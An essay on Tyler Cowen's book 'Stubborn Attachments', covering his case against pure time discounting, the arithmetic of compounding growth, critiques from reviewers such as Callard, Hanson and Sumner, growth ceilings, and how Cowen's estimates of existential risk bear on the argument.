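# Tyler Cowen's Stubborn Attachments: economic growth as a way to benefit the distant future

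## What the book argues

The economist Tyler Cowen argues in *Stubborn Attachments* (2018) that people who care about the distant future should want their societies to grow richer at the fastest rate they can sustain, so long as they respect human rights. On this view, most of the benefit goes to people who will live long after everyone now alive has died.

The book is part of a wider discussion of what the living owe to people not yet born. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. Many longtermists work on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Longtermism developed largely within effective altruism, a movement that applies evidence and reasoning to charity. Cowen admires the movement but complained in a 2019 Cato Unbound symposium, introduced by *About this Issue*, that its discussions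 give economic growth "short shrift".

### From a discount rate to a book

Economists discount future costs and benefits, counting them for less than present ones by some yearly percentage. The philosopher Derek Parfit attacked discounting in social policy in the early 1980s, in *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, and again in an appendix to *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Cowen and Parfit then wrote a chapter together, "Against the Social Discount Rate" (1992). They asked readers to imagine dying of cancer at twenty-one because Cleopatra wanted more dessert one evening. They argued that the two thousand years in between would not make the death any easier to justify.

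In a law review article, *Caring about the Distant Future*, Cowen (2007) drew the practical conclusion that governments should maximise the rate of sustainable economic growth, which he called the "Principle of Growth". He treated rights as an optional addition and offered the principle as a rough guide to decisions, without claiming that it was the best ethical theory. By 2018, growth and rights were his "two and only two" stubborn attachments. Cowen worked on the book for about twenty years and cut much of the material on existential risk from earlier drafts, as he told Rob Wiblin of the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours in Conversations with Tyler's *Rob Wiblin interviews Tyler on Stubborn Attachments (BONUS)* (2018).

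The finished argument has five steps:

1. Wealth supports many different values. Life in a much wealthier society is better for virtually everyone, whatever they happen to care about most.
2. Growth compounds. A small difference in the growth rate, kept up for long enough, becomes a very large difference in wealth.
3. The well-being of future people does not matter less merely because it comes later.
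4. Sustainable growth, meaning growth that can continue without bringing on collapse, therefore comes before almost every other aim of policy.
5. Near-absolute human rights limit the pursuit of growth. Some acts are wrong even if they would make the future richer.

Cowen compares a well-functioning modern economy to the Crusonia plant, an imaginary plant he borrows from the Chicago economist Frank Knight. The plant keeps growing from its own seeds, as an apple tree might if every fallen apple became another tree. Anyone who owned one and cared about the future would look after it very carefully. Cowen thinks such an economy grows in the same way, because most new ideas survive and people build on them.

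### What counts as wealth

Cowen measures growth by Wealth Plus, which adds leisure, household production and environmental amenities to GDP as governments now measure it. In 2007 he called an earlier version of this measure "true GDP". An eighteen-hour working day might raise measured GDP, but it would not maximise Wealth Plus because of the lost leisure and burnout. Cowen also does not want growth at breakneck speed. He gives the example of Iran, where the Shah's forced modernisation produced high growth for a while and then a revolution, after which the economy did poorly.

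Cowen is a pluralist who thinks that truth, beauty and justice matter in their own right, alongside happiness. His argument for growth needs this pluralism because the link between wealth and happiness is open to doubt. Surveys he reviewed in 2007 suggested that average happiness barely rises with national income above roughly $10,000 a head. Cowen answered that richer people adopt a higher standard for calling themselves happy, and that surveys leave out people who died for lack of medicine. The second point is hard to dispute, but the first is a conjecture that could explain away almost any flat survey result. He has since conceded, in his Cato Unbound essay, that beyond a threshold of comfort a utilitarian, who counts only well-being, has "good but still modest reasons" to want more wealth, though he thinks a pluralist has compelling ones.

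Reviewers have questioned Wealth Plus as a measure. Robin Hanson, Cowen's colleague at George Mason, complained in his Overcoming Bias review, *Stubborn Attachments*, that it includes any good thing a reader could want, so nobody can object that growth will damage something good. A reviewer in *Regulation*, a Cato Institute magazine, cited the economist Kenneth Arrow's proof that no procedure can turn every possible set of individual rankings into one consistent social ranking while meeting a few mild-looking conditions. Society then has no single preference for Wealth Plus to measure, and somebody has to choose the weights. The choice could matter a good deal. In Saverocity's *Book review Stubborn Attachments growth and welfare*, a blogger who gives the environment a high weight imagines his own version of Wealth Plus stagnating over the centuries in which Cowen's compounds.

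Arrow's theorem is a weaker objection here than the reviewer supposed. One of Arrow's conditions is that society should prefer whatever everybody prefers, and Cowen relies on comparisons where nearly everybody would agree, such as Denmark today against Denmark in 1930. The weights given to the ingredients of Wealth Plus do matter when those ingredients move in opposite directions, as when an economy grows by using up its wild places. Cowen admits that the book gives little guidance on how to weigh the interests of humans against those of nature.

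### Why Cowen discounts money but not well-being

Cowen has no quarrel with a firm that discounts its cash flows. A dollar today can earn a return and become more than a dollar next year, and people in a richer future will get less out of an extra dollar than people do now. Economists commonly write the discount rate on consumption as

ρ = δ + ηg

where g is the growth rate of consumption, η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer, and δ is pure time preference, the discount for lateness alone. Suppose that consumption grows at 2 percent, η is 1 and δ is zero. A planner would then discount consumption at 2 percent a year and well-being not at all. Cowen objects only to δ, and only between generations. A diner may be impatient for a steak, but great-great-grandchildren who do not yet exist are not sitting around waiting. And nobody can invest well-being at interest.

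Cowen shows what is at stake in a table of how many future benefits equal one present benefit at different rates:

| Years ahead | 1% | 3% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.3 | 2.4 | 4.3 | 17.4 |
| 50 | 1.6 | 4.3 | 11.4 | 117.3 |
| 100 | 2.7 | 19.2 | 131.5 | 13,780.6 |
| 500 | 144.7 | 2.6 million | 39.3 billion | about 5 × 10²⁰ |

At a discount rate of 5 percent, saving one life now would be worth as much as saving 39 billion lives in 500 years. Over a long enough period, any positive rate makes one present life worth more than the survival of the human race.

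He adds an example from physics. A crew that left Earth at close to the speed of light could return millions of years later by Earth's calendar, having hardly aged. A planner who discounted well-being by calendar date would have almost no reason to give the crew enough fuel to land safely. If that is absurd, Cowen asks, how do the astronauts differ from anyone else who will be alive at that date? The philosopher Agnes Callard, in Cato Unbound's *A Strange Argument for the Commonplace*, calls this a half-joke. She thinks the real argument is the analogy with space, that if physical distance does not matter morally, distance in time should not either. She is probably right, since Cowen himself relied only a little on the physics. He remarked that it would be odd if a defence of discounting needed Einstein to be wrong.

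Partiality poses a more serious challenge. Mogensen, in *The only ethical argument for positive delta*, notes that moral philosophers broadly agree on a zero discount rate, but argues that people may have special reasons to favour some generations over others. This is awkward for Cowen, who elsewhere recommends loyalty to family and friends. He falls back on saying that the rate need not be exactly zero, provided the chance of a much better future still has decisive weight. But even a rate of 1 percent a year divides the value of a benefit five centuries away by about 145.

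### When some people gain and others lose

Almost every policy helps some people and hurts others, and economists have no agreed way of adding up the gains and losses. The usual cost-benefit test approves a policy if the winners could in principle compensate the losers, though in practice they seldom do. Cowen finds this test weak when gains and losses are close but much stronger when the gains are overwhelming, as the gains from growth become over time. His benchmark in 2007 was a threefold lead in income, at which he expects people with quite different values to prefer the richer society. He also points out that people migrate to richer places when they can.

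Formally, Cowen uses an overtaking criterion, under which one path for society is better than another if, from some date onward, its running total of well-being stays higher. Economists usually apply the criterion over an infinite future. Cowen requires only that the lead last "long enough", for instance fifty or two hundred years with no end in sight.

Cowen acknowledges that some people still lose under a pro-growth policy, and many of those who gain would not have existed under another policy. Parfit gave the example of a society that buries nuclear waste. The decision changes when couples conceive, so the people whom the waste later kills would never have existed without it. Judged person by person, the burial harmed none of them. Cowen avoids this conclusion by comparing the total good in the two futures instead. He told Wiblin that this makes his argument "a little oddly collectivist",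 which is a real problem for a defender of individual liberty.

### Acting without knowing the remote effects

If small acts change who is born, nobody can foresee their long-term effects. A driver who stops at a traffic light could shift the timing of other people's days and so lead to the birth of a tyrant generations later. The philosopher James Lenman used this to object to consequentialism, the view that an act is right or wrong because of its results. *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay on Lenman's paper of that name, sets out his argument. It says that we have no idea of the long-term effects of anything we do, so we have no idea what consequentialist reasons we have. Since an adequate ethical theory must guide us, the argument concludes that consequentialism is inadequate.

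In *The Epistemic Problem Does Not Refute Consequentialism* (2006), Cowen argued that some short-run benefits are large enough to pursue no matter how widely estimates of the long-run effects vary. He added that the objection from uncertainty assumes complete ignorance, and that even a slight idea of some major consequences weakens it. In the book, the large benefit is in the far future. Cowen argues that a much richer civilisation is so big a goal that its expected value stands out above the "froth" of uncertainty around each particular choice.

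This later answer is harder to defend. A doctor can see a short-run benefit, but a growth policy brings a large distant benefit only if its effects last, and nobody knows whether they will. Cowen calls a version of this problem the book's weakest point, since progress may revert to the mean and leave no enduring benefits to pursue. He recommends investing in good institutions and norms, which should help in many possible futures. He also recommends holding opinions on particular policies loosely, because even the best available growth policy might have only a 2 percent chance of being right, compared with 1 percent for each alternative.

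Uncertainty also supports Cowen's view of rights. Someone choosing between killing a baby and losing $5 billion of GDP cannot tell what either would lead to in the long run. The philosopher's standard case, in which one terrible act reliably produces a great good, therefore hardly ever comes up, and people can obey the rule against killing without fearing that they are wrecking the future. But this reasoning covers only sums that are small compared with the growth of a whole economy. Where the stakes are larger, the case for obeying the rule depends on the rights alone, and Cowen does not say which rights he means. He grounds them in intuition, calls them a "placeholder", and leaves open whether letting people die can violate them.

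### How much would change

In her review, Callard says that Cowen starts from "utilitarianism run rampant", in which everyone who will ever live counts equally, and ends by advising people to be loyal to their families, stay productive and protect existing institutions. She reads the book as a reply to Peter Singer, who argued that distance is no excuse for letting strangers die and drew very demanding conclusions about giving. On her reading, once future people count as well, Cowen can answer that wealth left to compound does more good than wealth given away. She thinks his conservatism follows from his premises, because if people must serve a future they cannot foresee, the best they can do is keep things roughly as they are.

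Cowen protested that he was "more of a radical" than Callard realised. He would spend much less on the elderly and much more on the young, contrary to the policy of nearly every rich country. He also thinks most people should give up intoxicants and donate at least a tenth of their income. Callard replied in Cato Unbound's *When Economics Fails* (2019) that, as far as she could tell, the personal advice is not in the book. The proposal about the elderly is, but she pointed out that Cowen does not base it on growth. He suggests that replacement cost should have some bearing on the value of a life, as it does with houses, but she answered that one human being cannot replace another. She added that cutting care for the old might even slow growth, if people take more risks when they can count on help later.

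Callard has the stronger argument on replacement, but Cowen could have used other grounds. In 2007 he listed Medicare, the American public health insurance for older people, among policies that favour the wealthy elderly at the expense of future growth, though he asserted this without showing it. Eden's *The Cross-Sectional Implications of the Social Discount Rate* (2023) finds that, under standard economic assumptions, the choice of a discount rate for future generations also determines how to weigh the interests of different age groups living now. If those assumptions hold, a low discount rate is a radical proposal by itself, because giving more weight to the future means giving less to the old.

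Hanson accepted the book's main claims and wanted to know what they would require in practice. He found little in its recommendations beyond more investment and more growth, so he drew up his own list. It included an end to taxes on bequests, payments for innovation, twenty-year terms in Congress, contracts by which people could sell themselves into slavery, and freedom for long-lived funds to reinvest their returns until they own most of the world's assets. He asked whether Cowen would endorse these policies or find that each violates somebody's rights. Cowen replied on Twitter that he was already on record as supporting much of the list, though not presidents for life, which Hanson had also suggested. He said one purpose of the book was to stop readers "obsessing over particular policies".

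That is a fair answer about policy. Cowen has written on specific measures for years, and in Reason's *Tyler Cowen's Gospel of Prosperity* he blamed poor schooling and limits on building in big cities for holding America back. But the answer doesn't resolve the question about rights. Two readers could accept all five steps and still disagree over whether a perpetual fund that owns most of the world's housing is good growth policy or a violation of rights, and nothing in the book would settle it.

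## How far compounding growth can reach

Cowen's argument relies on a chain of effects that begins with an action today. An engineer finds a cheaper way to make steel, or a government makes its courts more reliable. Firms then produce more from the same labour and materials. Some of the extra output pays for research, schools and equipment, and the next inventors start from a larger stock of ideas.

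Growth today can fail to benefit the distant future in two ways. War or bad government can destroy what people have built, and an inventor might only have brought forward an idea that somebody else would have had a few years later. Cowen's comparison with the Crusonia plant assumes that most gains survive, and Wiblin offered some statistical support for this on Conversations with Tyler. In some countries' records, shocks to output look permanent, with the economy continuing from its new level instead of returning to the old trend. But a few decades of data are not enough to distinguish a permanent shock from one that fades over several centuries.

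### The arithmetic of small differences

Suppose that one society's income grows at a rate g each year and that another, which starts out equally rich, grows faster by d. After T years the second society is richer by a factor of

((1 + g + d) / (1 + g))^T

The table applies the formula to a society that would otherwise grow at 2 percent. The top row shows a one-time gain of 1 percent with no change in the growth rate.

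| Change | 50 years | 100 years | 200 years | 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-off gain of 1% | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| 0.1 points faster | 1.05 | 1.10 | 1.22 | 1.63 |
| 0.5 points faster | 1.28 | 1.63 | 2.66 | 11.5 |
| 1 point faster | 1.63 | 2.65 | 7.0 | 131 |
| 2 points faster | 2.64 | 7.0 | 48.6 | about 16,500 |

Cowen's favourite example is the United States between 1870 and 1990. He calculates that if it had grown one percentage point less each year, Americans in 1990 would have been no richer than Mexicans. Over those 120 years, a one-point difference compounds to make income about 3.3 times as high. He also calculates that two extra points of growth triple income in 55.5 years relative to a slower society. That figure assumes the slower society does not grow at all, but if it grew 2 percent a year, the tripling would take only slightly longer, 56.6 years.

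Max Daniel, a researcher in effective altruism, extended the calculation to five centuries in *Progress studies vs. longtermist EA* (2021). Over 500 years, income doubles about 21 times at 3 percent growth and about 14 times at 2 percent. The seven extra doublings make the faster society about 130 times richer. Daniel rounded this to 100 and compared it with the change in the world economy since 1900.

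These sums assume steady growth, which is recent. For most of the past thousand years, growth was far below 1 percent a year. Had it averaged 1 percent, income would have multiplied about 21,000 times, far more than it actually did. So Cowen can't have been literally right when he told Wiblin that everyone would now live in extreme poverty if growth had been a percentage point lower throughout that period. Cowen himself thinks growth comes in spurts, each driven by a technology with many uses, such as engines that burn fossil fuel.

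### Levels and rates

Economists call the gain in the top row a level effect, because it raises income once by a fixed share. A rate effect changes how fast income grows, so the gap keeps widening. If a tax reform makes an economy 1 percent more productive permanently, the economy is still 1 percent richer after 500 years. That 1 percent is worth many more dollars by then, but a society growing at 2 percent a year still reaches each income level only about six months sooner than it would have without the reform.

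In 2007 Cowen used light bulbs to explain the difference between a temporary benefit, a recurring benefit and faster growth. Making every existing bulb brighter for a year soon stops mattering. A new kind of bulb that lasts longer brings a benefit every year. A laboratory that speeds up the discovery of better bulbs raises the growth rate, and people who refuse to discount the future should care most about the laboratory. He proposed that governments stop running cost-benefit analyses of large policies and instead ask whether each one raises or lowers growth.

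That test is useful only if many policies have rate effects, and economists' models differ on this. In Robert Solow's standard model, extra capital brings diminishing returns. An earthquake that destroys factories raises the return on building new ones, so people invest and the economy climbs back towards its old path. Cowen compares this to a lobster regrowing a lost limb. In Solow's model, only faster technological progress can raise growth permanently. In increasing-returns models, a larger economy produces more ideas and therefore grows faster. A loss then also reduces future growth, much as losing a colony of fertile rabbits means losing all their descendants.

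The political implications depend on the growth model. If Solow's model is right, a welfare state that wastes some output mostly imposes a one-off cost, and people today can afford to be generous. With increasing returns, the same waste makes everyone poorer for centuries. Cowen also suggested in 2007 that many costs of global warming, such as moving coastal towns, were one-off, while limits on emissions might slow growth permanently. He allowed that more frequent storms could reverse the conclusion. His example depends on emission limits reducing the rate of growth and not only the level of output, but he gave no evidence that they would.

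Cowen argued that even a modest chance of a lasting effect on the growth rate should carry great weight, though he didn't claim to know which model was right. If a reform has a 10 percent chance of permanently adding 0.1 percentage points to annual growth, and otherwise does nothing, its expected benefit overtakes that of a certain one-off gain of 1 percent after about 97 years. After 500 years it is more than six times as large. The same arithmetic applies to reforms that slow growth, so it gives little guidance to anyone who can't tell whether a reform is more likely to speed growth up or slow it down.

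### Why lasting rate effects may be rare

A model developed by the Stanford economist Charles Jones suggests that very few policies change the growth rate for good. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, starts from the fact that any number of people can use an idea at once. A million workers need a million computers, but somebody has to write a spreadsheet program only once. Income per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, which researchers add to. In the model the stock of ideas, A, grows at the rate

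R^λ / A^β

where R is the number of researchers, λ allows for researchers duplicating one another's work, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the stock grows. If β is above zero, a fixed number of researchers produces ever slower growth. To keep A growing at a steady rate, R^λ has to grow as fast as A^β. In the long run the number of researchers can grow only as fast as the population, at a rate n, so income per person grows at γn, where γ is a constant that combines λ, β and the importance of ideas in production.

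In Jones's model, only population growth affects the long-run growth rate. With his value of about one third for γ, a country that doubled the share of its people doing research (from a small base, and ignoring ideas from abroad) would end up about 26 percent richer than otherwise, but would then grow no faster than before. Economists call the model semi-endogenous because people's choices determine the level of income but not its long-run growth rate.

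There is good evidence that ideas are getting harder to find. The number of transistors on a computer chip grew by about 35 percent a year for decades after 1971, but Jones and his co-authors found that keeping up that pace took 18 times as much research effort by the end as at the start. They found the same pattern in crops, medicine and the American economy as a whole.

American income per person has grown by roughly 2 percent a year since the 1950s, and Jones then breaks that growth down by source. By his admittedly rough estimate, 0.7 points came from a rising share of people in research, 0.5 from more schooling, 0.3 from better use of talent and resources, and 0.2 from more people in work. Only the remaining 0.3 came from population growth. All the other sources must run out. People can't spend ever more years at school, for example. Growth would then fall to about 0.3 percent a year,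 and to zero if the population stopped growing.

Cowen told Wiblin that he expected world population to stabilise and then decline a little. This is awkward for his argument, because in Jones's model such a population cannot sustain centuries of steady growth unless the supply of researchers grows in some other way. Jones discusses two ways it could. Many talented people in China and India, and many women everywhere, never had the chance to become inventors, though their number is finite. Artificial intelligence might also do the research itself, which could raise the growth rate.

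The economist Scott Sumner, who reviewed the book for Econlib in 2018, reached a similar conclusion without a formal model. He guessed that about 99 percent of growth policies raise only the level of income. In his view, science and technology set a rising global potential, and each country's policies determine how close it comes to that potential. Good reforms might take North Korea from 10 percent of that potential to South Korea's 60 percent, but the gain would stop there.

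The case for growth policy can survive this criticism in a more modest form. By Jones's own figures, level effects account for more than 80 percent of American growth since 1950, and they can take a long time to take full effect. Suppose productivity is growing at 2 percent a year and its long-run rate is 1 percent. If ideas become harder to find as quickly as they have in the American economy as a whole, growth falls to 1.5 percent in 14 years. At the slower rate Jones estimates for computer chips, the same fall takes 203 years. A reform that takes a country from North Korean to South Korean incomes is worth a great deal, whatever happens to growth afterwards. But very few policies could produce Daniel's factor of 130, which requires an extra percentage point of growth every year for five centuries.

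### Do early advantages last?

Even a level effect must last to help people in the distant future. Cowen told Wiblin that countries which did well several hundred years ago still tend to do well, and mentioned a paper that traced the advantage back to the year 500.

In the most ambitious study of this kind, *Was the Wealth of Nations Determined in 1000 BC?*, Comin, Easterly and Gong (2010) recorded which technologies people used in the territories of more than a hundred modern countries in 1000 BC, in 0 AD and in 1500, before European colonisation. For the two earlier dates they checked for basics such as writing, wheeled vehicles and iron tools. For 1500 they used 24 technologies, including printing, steel and ocean-going ships. They averaged the results across five sectors into a score between 0 and 1. In 1500 Western Europe scored 0.94 and China 0.88, while Africa averaged 0.32 and the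 Americas 0.14.

The scores for 1500 predicted which countries are rich today, even among countries on the same continent. The scores for 1000 BC and 0 AD predicted technology in 1500 but did not reliably predict present income. Comin and colleagues think old technology makes new technology easier to adopt, as when skill in metalworking helped Gutenberg build his press. They found the same persistence within single sectors after removing each country's overall average, which counts against the simpler explanation that some countries have always had better institutions.

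The link was much stronger when they traced people rather than places, giving each country the scores of the lands its inhabitants' ancestors came from. Oceania had the lowest average of any region in 1500 and has the highest today, mainly because Europeans settled in Australia and New Zealand. The economists Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson had earlier described a "reversal of fortune" among former European colonies, where the places that were richest in 1500 tend to be poorer now. They attributed the reversal to the institutions Europeans set up, which extracted wealth from rich, crowded places and protected property where Europeans settled in large numbers. Both findings can be true if skills and institutions travel with people. Together they give little reason to expect prosperity built up in one place to stay there, since conquest undid it in many of these cases.

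The economic historian Morgan Kelly has raised a statistical objection to the whole literature. Neighbouring countries resemble one another in many ways, so a hundred countries provide far less independent evidence than a hundred separate experiments would. Kelly replaced the historical variables in many well-known studies with artificial noise that had similar values in nearby places, and the noise often explained modern outcomes just as well. Comin and colleagues took some precautions, such as controlling for continent and for whether countries once belonged to the same empire, but these do not fully remove the problem.

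Even a secure result would not fully support Cowen's argument. These studies compare whole civilisations whose differences built up over thousands of years. They cannot show whether the gain from one reform or invention lasts for centuries, especially since ideas spread. Jones points out that countries such as Kenya, Japan and France grow largely by using ideas from elsewhere. The spread of ideas helps Cowen's case in one way, because a useful idea benefits the whole world, but it also makes one country's lead a poor measure of how much richer the world has become.

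### From income to well-being

Over five centuries, an annual income of $10,000 grows to about $200 million at 2 percent a year and $26 billion at 3 percent. The larger income is about 130 times the smaller, but it is hard to believe that the person earning it would live 130 times better.

Economists often assume that each doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being (η = 1 in the discounting formula). On that assumption, the faster society has gained about one and a half times as much well-being as the slower one, because its income has doubled 21.3 times rather than 14.3. Sumner is more pessimistic. He would not be surprised if each doubling raised well-being by only 1 or 2 percent once people have the necessities. The seven extra doublings would then make people 7 to 15 percent better off.

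The same assumption makes gains to poor people look very large. Cowen notes that a typical migrant from rural Mexico to the United States goes from earning $2 a day to $10 an hour. Over an eight-hour day that is a fortyfold rise, or more than five doublings, before allowing for higher American prices. The move gives the migrant about three quarters as many doublings as an extra percentage point of annual growth would produce in 500 years. Cowen uses the example to show that rich economies help the poor by absorbing immigrants, and he also argues that growth will do more for poor people over time than redistribution. But if doublings are what count, it matters a great deal who gets the growth, and a single growth rate for the whole economy doesn't show that.

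Cowen accepts that there are limits to how good a life can become. When Wiblin asked on Conversations with Tyler whether technology might make life a hundred or a thousand times better, Cowen said he thought "twice as good and quite a bit longer" was possible. He expects people to eventually learn to make themselves happier or more fulfilled by acting directly on the brain. After that, he said, growth would become "a numbers game", in which a richer civilisation supports more and more very happy people. He saw no obvious limit to this.

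This answer restores the large numbers, since a thousand happy lives plausibly contain a thousand times as much well-being as one. But it assumes that creating more happy people makes the world better, which many philosophers reject and the argument for growth did not need before. It also fits badly with Cowen's own forecast of a stable or shrinking population. If the number of people is what ultimately matters, a growth policy must eventually lead to more people, and higher incomes alone will not ensure that.

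### The ceiling

William MacAskill, a philosopher and one of the leaders of effective altruism, raised a physical objection with Cowen on the podcast Conversations with Tyler (*William MacAskill on Effective Altruism, Moral Progress, and Cultural Innovation*, 2022). If the world economy grew at 2 percent a year for 10,000 years, it would be about 10⁸⁶ times its present size (MacAskill said 10⁸⁷). There are about 10⁶⁷ atoms within 10,000 light years of Earth, so each atom would have to yield about 10¹⁹ times everything the world produces today. MacAskill concluded that growth must slow down and that output must eventually plateau.

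Daniel gives the physical reason for this. A given amount of energy can produce only a limited amount of value, and a civilisation can gather more energy only by spreading through space. Since nothing travels faster than light, the volume it can reach grows at most with the cube of time. Exponential growth would exceed that limit within a few thousand years.

If growth eventually reaches a plateau, the benefit of faster growth is temporary. If the ceiling were one present-day world economy for each of those atoms, growth at 2 percent would reach it in about 7,800 years and growth at 3 percent in about 5,200. The faster-growing civilisation would be enormously richer until the slower one reached the ceiling 2,600 years after it, and from then on the two would be equally rich. MacAskill concluded that permanent changes, such as those to a civilisation's survival or values, matter more.

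Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of progress and advocates for more of it, did not trust anyone to extrapolate so far. He wondered whether people might come to value arrangements of matter more than matter itself, which would leave room for growth by many more orders of magnitude. He also suggested that even someone who refuses to discount future well-being should discount claims about the distant future because they are so uncertain. Daniel replied that processing information takes energy too, and that if our understanding of physics turned out to be that wrong, he would not know what to do and would have no particular reason to choose economic growth.

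Crawford is right that nobody knows where the ceiling is, but the argument barely depends on its exact height. If the true ceiling were a trillion times higher than in the example, growth at 2 percent would take only 1,400 more years to reach it. The conclusion fails only if growth has no ceiling at all or civilisation ends before reaching it. Cowen expects the second. When Wiblin asked him whether the economy would level off once people had made the best possible use of all the matter within reach, he answered that the world would end first.

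## How long civilisation will last, and what Cowen says about existential risk

Cowen's forecast that the world will end before growth runs out of room raises a question that Wiblin asked him on Conversations with Tyler in 2018: why try to raise the growth rate instead of making sure that growth never falls to zero?

### Growth and stability together

Cowen answered that his principle already covers survival, because he wants to maximise sustainable growth, and growth that ends in collapse is not sustainable. He had cut the material on existential risk from his drafts because other writers, starting with the judge Richard Posner, had covered the subject. He said he never repudiated any of that material.

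He also argued that growth and stability usually go together. Poor societies are easier to conquer and less able to survive a drought. If the United States stopped growing, he expected its debts to squeeze spending on science and defence, and many free countries to collapse or lose their freedom. Wiblin replied that this supports enough growth to keep a society strong and hopeful, which may be well below the maximum. Going from 4 percent growth to 8 percent might not make anyone safer. Cowen said America was growing at only 2.7 percent in a strong recovery, which was nowhere near too fast. He may be right about America in 2018, but that does not show that growth and safety go together in general.

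The two men disagreed about the Soviet Union for the same reason. Cowen counted its rapid growth under Stalin as a huge benefit, since the Soviets went on to stop the Nazis. Wiblin pointed out that the same growth helped a dictatorship build nuclear weapons, and that someone in 1949 might have expected the standoff to end in disaster. It is much easier to judge afterwards whether growth made the world safer.

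Wiblin said he would almost always advise people to work on preventing nuclear war before growth, because so few people work on the nuclear risk. Cowen recommended that work too and called nuclear weapons "always the number one issue". But he did not know what someone who was not a president or a legislator could do in practice, whereas most people can do something for growth. He said that Emergent Ventures, his grant programme, would be keen to fund good ideas for reducing the risk. Cowen's answer is reasonable advice for most people but weaker for a talented person choosing a career because, as Wiblin noted, businesses and workers already earn money by making the economy grow.

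The economist Eli Dourado asked in 2019 how much growth a society should give up for safety. Cowen replied, in Cato Unbound's *Replies on Civilization, Existential Risks, and Utility*, that high-quality institutions are the best way to get both. He admitted that growth and safety will sometimes conflict and that he does not explain in his book what to do then, though he puts special weight on avoiding extinction. Better courts and public health agencies probably do serve both aims, but a government deciding whether to allow research that is profitable and dangerous still needs to know how much growth to give up for safety.

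### Why the horizon matters

The case for growth depends on how long advanced civilisation can be expected to last. If it will end very soon, growth has no time to compound. Cowen conceded in 2007 that if the world were going to end tomorrow, "we should just throw a party". He told Wiblin that the main rival to his own view was the belief that civilisation won't last long, and that he could not refute it.

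A very long horizon also weakens his case for growth. In 2020 Cowen told Dwarkesh Patel, in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Tyler Cowen*, that people who expect civilisation to last long enough end up caring only about safety. To see roughly why, suppose that one policy brings all future progress forward by ten years, and another raises the chance of surviving this century by one percentage point. If the date of civilisation's end is fixed, the first policy is worth roughly ten extra years at the high living standards of the future. The second is worth about 1 percent of the whole future, which is at most seven years if civilisation would last another 700, but 10,000 years if it would last a million.

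Cowen's argument therefore depends on a time horizon of centuries or a few thousand years. He told Wiblin that even if everything ended in 10,000 years, faster growth now would still greatly benefit billions of people. At a Foresight Institute seminar, he acknowledged that over extremely long timescales existential risk would matter far more than growth, and said his argument works best for people who expect a more modest future.

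However, the long timescales are hard to exclude. The pseudonymous blogger Applied Divinity Studies made this objection in a review that Cowen praised and excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *The Moral Foundations of Progress* (2021). Suppose there is a 99 percent chance that civilisation lasts 1,000 years and a 1 percent chance that it lasts a million. The shorter future adds 990 years to the expected total and the longer one adds 10,000. The shorter future would count for more only if the chance of the longer one were below about 0.1 percent.

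In a later comment on *Progress studies vs. longtermist EA*, the blogger wrote that Cowen privately accepted that the far future matters in such calculations, but thought people should respond by improving institutions. In public, Cowen has compared these calculations to Pascal's wager, in which a tiny chance of an infinite reward outweighs everything else.

### Cowen's estimates

Cowen thinks war will probably end civilisation. The risk in any one year is small, but he argues that a major war will happen eventually. He doubts Steven Pinker's view that violence is in lasting decline, and thinks the same history shows major wars becoming rarer but worse. He also expects very destructive weapons to become cheap, and asked Patel what would happen when a nuclear weapon costs $50,000.

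If the risk of collapse is r every year, the chance of lasting T years is (1 − r)^T and the average time until collapse is 1/r years. The table gives the yearly risks implied by Cowen's remarks, treating the middle of each range as this average.

| Cowen's remark | Implied yearly risk | Chance of collapse within 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2018, to Wiblin: at least a 10% chance of collapse within 1,000 years | at least 0.01% | at least 10% |
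| Talk at Stanford: perhaps another 600 or 700 years | 0.15% | 79% |
| 2020, to Patel, recalling that talk: 700 or 800 years | 0.13% | 74% |
| 2022, at St Andrews: probably under 1,000 years | over 0.07% | over 50% |

The figures are compatible, since the first is only a lower bound. But a yearly risk of 0.01 percent would give civilisation about 9,500 more years on average, and 0.15 percent would give it 650. Cowen did not offer any of them as a careful forecast. The Stanford figure is recorded in a reader's quotation on *Progress studies vs. longtermist EA*, and Cowen told Patel that he had been half joking and barely remembered saying it.

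Cowen told Wiblin that the chance of two countries exchanging nuclear weapons within 30 years was "easily, say, 5 percent". That is about 0.17 percent a year, or one exchange every 585 years on average. If nuclear war is the main danger, a horizon of 650 years requires nearly every exchange to bring down civilisation. The uncertainty seems to lie in how destabilising an exchange would be, which Cowen said nobody knows. If only one exchange in ten brought down civilisation, the average wait for a collapse would be nearly 6,000 years.

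History is little help in choosing between these figures. Cowen writes that the average civilisation has lasted only about 400 years, but that average is for individual societies, and civilisation continued elsewhere when Rome fell.

What happens after a collapse also matters. Cowen's 10 percent estimate was for a return to a much poorer and more violent world, with some survivors. If they rebuilt, the gains from today's growth might be lost while most of humanity's future still lay ahead. A short horizon for the present economy would then be no reason to ignore the distant future. But Cowen does not expect a recovery. In a talk at the University of St Andrews in December 2022, he said that a major nuclear war would set people back many millennia, with no obvious way to recover and no means of deflecting an asteroid in the meantime.

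### What high risk does to the value of safety

Wiblin thought a high risk could be a reason to work on safety. If civilisation has a 1 percent chance of ending every year, surviving this year achieves less, because something else will probably end it before long. But there is also more risk to reduce, and some of it may be easy to reduce.

A simple model shows how these two considerations balance. The philosopher Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, built on earlier work by Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Suppose that every century civilisation gets through is worth v, and that it faces the same risk r in each. The expected value of the future is then

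v(1 − r) / r

An effort that cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, without changing the risk in later centuries, adds f × v. This gain doesn't depend on the size of the risk. Halving a 20 percent risk removes more danger than halving a 2 percent risk, but it saves a shorter future, and the two effects cancel exactly. Eliminating all of this century's risk is worth one century. So Wiblin's reply works only if large risks are easier to halve than small ones, which may be true but needs evidence.

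Pessimism about risk weakens the case for safety even more if life keeps improving. If the first century is worth v, the second 2v, the third 3v and so on, then eliminating this century's risk is worth v/r, where r is the risk per century. That is 50v when the risk is 2 percent, but only 5v when it is 20 percent.

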